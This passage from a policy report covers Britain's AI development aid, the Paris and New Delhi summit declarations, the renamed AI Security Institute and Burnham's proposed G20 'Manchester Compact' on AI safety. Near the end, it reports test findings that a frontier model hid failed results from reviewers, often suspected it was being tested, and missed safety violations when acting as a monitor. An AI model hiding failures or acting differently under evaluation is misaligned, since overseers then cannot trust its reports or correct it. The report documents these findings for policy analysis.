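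The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre known for randomised trials, will run the alliance with the research group IDinsight. Their experiments will compare people who receive a tool with similar people who do not. A trial of a chatbot like BESHTE could show whether its users were more likely to take an HIV test.

The second project, the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, combines frontier safety with capacity-building. It is based at the University of Cape Town, which leads it jointly with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. The hub will study AI risks in African conditions and develop tools to detect them in several African languages. It will also train students and policymakers, and try to give Africans a larger role in writing international rules. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*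 describes it as the first AI4D laboratory devoted to policy and governance.

The Cape Town hub comes close to the African Union safety institute that Liz Orembo has proposed, but on a smaller scale. It is a university laboratory, and its founders announced no budget and no right to examine models before release. It also looks beyond frontier safety to peace and threats to democracy. Even so, it gives African researchers money to decide for themselves which AI risks matter most, as the critics of Bletchley had asked.

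### Languages, computing and science

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Britain announced three more AI4D projects:

- The **Masakhane African Languages Hub** aims to make AI work in 40 African languages.
- The **AI4D Compute Hub**, at the University of Cape Town, will give African developers access to computing power.
- The **Asia AI4D Observatory** will study and support responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia. Four organisations will run it for three years, including the Sri Lankan research group LIRNEasia, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*.

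The languages and computing projects address the dependence on foreign systems and data that Okolo and Raji describe. The government said the languages hub could benefit up to 700 million people, but that figure counts potential users, and the government had already used it in 2023 for 46 languages. The announcement also did not increase Britain's total commitment. The £58 million it cited for AI4D equals the sums promised in 2023 and 2024, and the FCDO had reported an £8 million investment in African languages with the Gates Foundation almost a year earlier.

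In May 2026, Chapman announced a separate programme, AI for Development Science Breakthroughs. It will run three to five projects on weather forecasting, hardier crops and new drugs, according to FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*. Chapman called it a "modest investment" and named no sum. The programme is mainly a test of whether AI can speed up research on problems that affect poor countries. FCDO promises in *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* that local expertise will shape the work, but the programme focuses less than AI4D on building AI skills in those countries.

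### The cut in British aid

In February 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. Aid fell to £13.04 billion in 2025, or 0.43% of national income, according to *Statistics paint a bleak picture for the world’s most marginalised* (2026) by Bond, a network of British development charities. Bond warned that the deepest cuts were still to come. It had reported in 2025 that the FCDO's aid programme budget would fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28 (Bond, 2025).

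Britain may not reach even the lower target. Mitchell and Mannering estimate in *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* that aid will be £412 million short of 0.3% in 2027. Asked about the target in November 2026, Kirsty McNeill, the development minister in Andy Burnham's government, said that ministries now had fixed cash budgets. Spending could therefore be above or below 0.3% in any year, according to UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026).

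The FCDO has not announced a cut to AI4D, but it has not shown that the programme's funding is secure. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (2026), Wayan Vota, who writes about technology and aid, found only one budget line for digital development, which gives the FCDO's Global Tech department £70 million over three years. Vota could not confirm that this line funds AI4D, but calculated that if it does, the programme would take up about half of it. The FCDO's July 2026 spending priorities are humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature. AI4D's health projects fit these priorities better than its policy research does.

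The aid cuts could weaken AI4D's work even if its own budget survives. By 2028/29, Britain will reduce its yearly aid to each of 11 countries to £5 million, according to *UK aid spending to 2029*, a report by ICAI, the official aid watchdog. They include Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, which all have AI4D laboratories. Local British aid offices can help such laboratories expand their work, as the FCDO's office in Ghana did by paying for extra policy work there. The countries facing the largest cuts will have less money for this kind of support and for the clinics and schools where people would use the new tools.

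## Did Britain change course? The Paris refusal, the renamed institute and the G20 plan

In the month it decided to cut aid, Starmer's government refused to sign an international statement on AI and renamed its AI Safety Institute. The refusal and the new name looked like a break with the approach Britain took at Bletchley. But in November 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, put human control of frontier AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20.

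### The Paris statement

France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series on 10 and 11 February 2025, and chose a much wider subject than frontier AI. The final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or Paris statement. The signatories' first priority was to make AI more accessible "to reduce digital divides", and they stressed the urgent need to help developing countries build capacity. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, improve working conditions and make AI environmentally sustainable.

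Some of these aims came with projects. Founding members launched a public-interest AI platform to support work on data, computing power, skills and auditing. The signatories also welcomed a new observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added none on frontier models. They also reaffirmed a commitment, agreed at the United Nations, to start a global dialogue on governance and an independent scientific panel.

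The official list of signatories from the AI Action Summit (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Seven of the countries are African, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all attended Bletchley. China, India and Brazil also signed. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye backed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list. Britain and the United States were the only G7 members that did not sign.

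### Why Britain refused

A government spokesman said Britain agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The government also pointed out that it had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, Starmer's spokesperson said Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

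The wording of the Paris statement gives the official reasons some support. It does not mention national security, and it lists the work of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others but says little about how these efforts should fit together. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes Bletchley as unique in taking seriously the idea that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence. A government that cared most about frontier safety could reasonably have found the Paris text weak.

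But governments often sign weak texts, and the timing suggests American influence. The press had already reported that American officials disliked phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". The day before the refusal, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force". The next day, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Downing Street very likely knew something of the American position, though Washington may not have explained its reasons formally.

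Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the 2023 open letter, said it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in the statement or was "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". No public document shows which was the case.

A third explanation, that Labour now cared more about economic growth than about safety, accounts for the government's change of tone better than its refusal to sign. The government had just published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Kyle said that week that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But the signatories in Paris also wanted innovation to thrive. France, which wrote the statement, was as eager for growth as Britain, and politicians and companies at the summit promised hundreds of billions for AI infrastructure.

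Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the statement mattered less than the institutions and money that came out of the summit, such as a new foundation for public-interest AI.

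Bracken's argument also applies to the effect on developing countries. The Paris statement did not entitle them to money from its signatories, and Britain went on funding AI4D. The harm to Britain was mainly diplomatic, because it had stayed out of a text that put digital divides first and that the African Union Commission had signed.

### The renamed institute

Three days later, on 14 February 2025, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The change of name came with new work, set out in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*:

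- A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.
- AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses.
- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had published them openly.

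Kyle ruled out work on freedom of speech and on deciding "what counts as bias or discrimination". In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. His example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

Research on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control continued. Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it "at all costs", which suggests that Britain was not simply copying Vance's message.

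The institute's later work supports what he said. In December 2025 it published results from tests of more than 30 frontier models and reported that the models were becoming more capable of evading human control, according to MLex (2025). In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems would become harder for people to oversee.

In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both were mostly right, but AISI's founding remit had included biased outputs and other effects on society. Some research on society continued, including a five-language test, released in June 2026, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

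The decision to drop bias matters for the dispute over developing countries because many of the harms that Liz Orembo describes, such as unfair credit scoring, are forms of bias. British programmes on fairness may help with similar problems at home, but Kyle did not offer them to other countries. He also said that Britain would share the results of its wider testing with "our allies" and could not discuss them publicly. At Bletchley, governments had hoped to share results more widely.

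The AI Now Institute worried about the links with defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that AISI might investigate military uses of frontier AI, but warned that "superficial scrutiny" could give unsafe systems official approval. Khlaaf wanted evaluations kept independent of industry partnerships. Kyle's speech contains only a partial answer. He described AISI's staff as scientists doing "rigorous research" and said the testing was not a barrier to market access.

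On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A separate unit, Sovereign AI, made the deal, so it does not show that AISI was compromised. But the deal made the government a partner of a company whose models AISI tested, and Khlaaf had wanted evaluations kept separate from such partnerships.

### New Delhi as a test of the Paris refusal

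A year after refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain endorsed a broad declaration on sharing the benefits of AI in New Delhi. The official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) includes Britain and the United States among the 87 countries that endorsed it. The European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development also did so. Twelve of the countries are African, but Nigeria and South Africa, which both signed in Paris, are not on the list.

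The subjects were similar, but the Indian text is much more cautious.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Help with capacity-building; narrower inequalities | Affordable access to AI resources for "all countries" |
| Safety and security | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul; continued work on AI's risks to information | Importance of security; voluntary measures led by industry |
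| Environment | Sustainable AI; an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient and resilient AI |
| Human rights | Included, along with gender equality | Absent |
| Global governance | A UN dialogue and scientific panel | Absent; respect for "national sovereignty" |
| Market concentration | To be avoided | Absent |
| Britain and the United States | Neither signed | Both endorsed |

The words "inclusive", "sustainable" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments only "take note" of most of the projects they mention, including a charter on wider access to AI.

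Britain's stated reasons for refusing in Paris do not fit well with its decision to accept the text in New Delhi. On security, the governments wrote only that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, which is no stronger than what Britain had rejected in Paris. The complaint about governance is easier to reconcile with the later decision, since a government might refuse an unclear plan and then accept a text with no plan.

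The wording that American officials had disliked was gone, and Britain and the United States again made the same choice. This makes alignment with Washington the most likely of the three explanations, but does not prove it. Britain may also have wanted to support India as host, and by then every other G7 member was signing.

In New Delhi, developing countries gained broader agreement but weaker promises. Some of the more practical work took place outside the declaration. AI companies and other organisations voluntarily committed to developing data and tests for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). Such tests could find some of the deployment risks that Orembo describes.

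### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, and that September he proposed a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September (*PM speech at UNGA*, 2026), Burnham warned that AI would "multiply the threat" from cyber attacks and disinformation. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that he also said governments, rather than technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI.

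In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. By the end of November, the government had settled on loss of control as its main concern.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out the reasons in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

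The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter's evidence included tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced models. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested. When it reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when the testers also showed it the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. These results are a problem for any plan to have AI systems supervise one another.

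Burnham presented his response to senior MPs on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Openness:** developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
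3. **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
4. **Public benefit:** developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027 but has accepted that governments might need to start using safeguards earlier, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

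The first three guardrails develop ideas from Bletchley, where governments discussed control, asked companies to be open about risks and planned independent testing. The forum and the ambition have changed more. Sunak invited a group of countries and settled for general commitments, while Burnham wants common standards from an established group of major economies. AISI continued to study loss of control throughout the time between them, so there was neither a new Conservative policy nor a complete Labour reversal.

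### What the plan offers developing countries

For some developing countries, the G20 is a better forum than the Bletchley testing group, which did not include them. Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union are all G20 members. Since the G20 normally works by consensus, they could ask for help with capacity-building in return for their agreement.

Countries outside the G20 have less influence. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each had a seat at Bletchley, but would have to rely on the African Union to represent them in Manchester. They could still gain from the Compact. If developers had to report incidents publicly, a regulator in Nairobi could learn of a dangerous fault without having to test the model. Independent checks would also help governments that cannot afford their own, if those governments could see the results.

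Burnham also said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. This could become a form of capacity-building, which AISI has some experience of. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But Burnham did not say which countries could apply, what the budget was or what exactly AISI would provide. His stated aim was to make frontier models safe, so the offer may not extend to faulty welfare systems or poor translation.

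Britain's recent plans for cooperation have mostly involved wealthier countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada among the "middle powers" that Britain would work with on AI security (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A month later AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart. According to a Politico analysis relayed in a Greek report, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards, much as Gordon Brown did on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

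The November announcement does not mention developing countries, or help with data, skills or computing power. The fourth guardrail, which refers to science and medicine, comes closest but does not specify who would have access to the benefits. Britain already has projects that could fill this gap. For example, the AI4D safety hub in Cape Town could test models in African languages under the Compact, but the government has not announced any link between the hub and the Compact.

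### American and Chinese consent

Most leading models come from American or Chinese companies, so a Compact without both countries would leave out the developers that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part.

In September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask G20 members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Canada was expected to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The American request goes against one way of enforcing Burnham's four guardrails, but they do not strictly require a new body, because existing institutes could do the checks. The American position may also shift, as Curi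 (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, found the administration divided over AI policy at home.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, so it does not object to international texts on AI in general. Independent inspection of its companies' models would be a much larger request. US-China relations are also a problem. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries' positions moving further apart only months before Burnham announced the Compact.

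If they refuse, Britain could start with a smaller group. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Such a group could share testing methods and perhaps set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it could not make American or Chinese companies open their unreleased models to inspection.

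Britain cannot yet do that at home either. AISI still depends on voluntary access, and Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. Waiting could prevent conflicts with other countries' rules, but it weakens Britain's case for asking other governments to hold developers to account.

Earlier in 2026, another Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, warned that rapid progress might be possible only after a crisis. Burnham made his proposal soon after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested AI was involved. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes how the attack made AI risk more urgent in British politics. But it was not the kind of shared emergency that would force Washington and Beijing to agree.

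The New Delhi declaration won American support with voluntary measures and no plan for global governance. If Britain weakened the Compact in the same way to win agreement, the independent checks would probably be among the first provisions removed, and countries that cannot test models themselves would lose the most.
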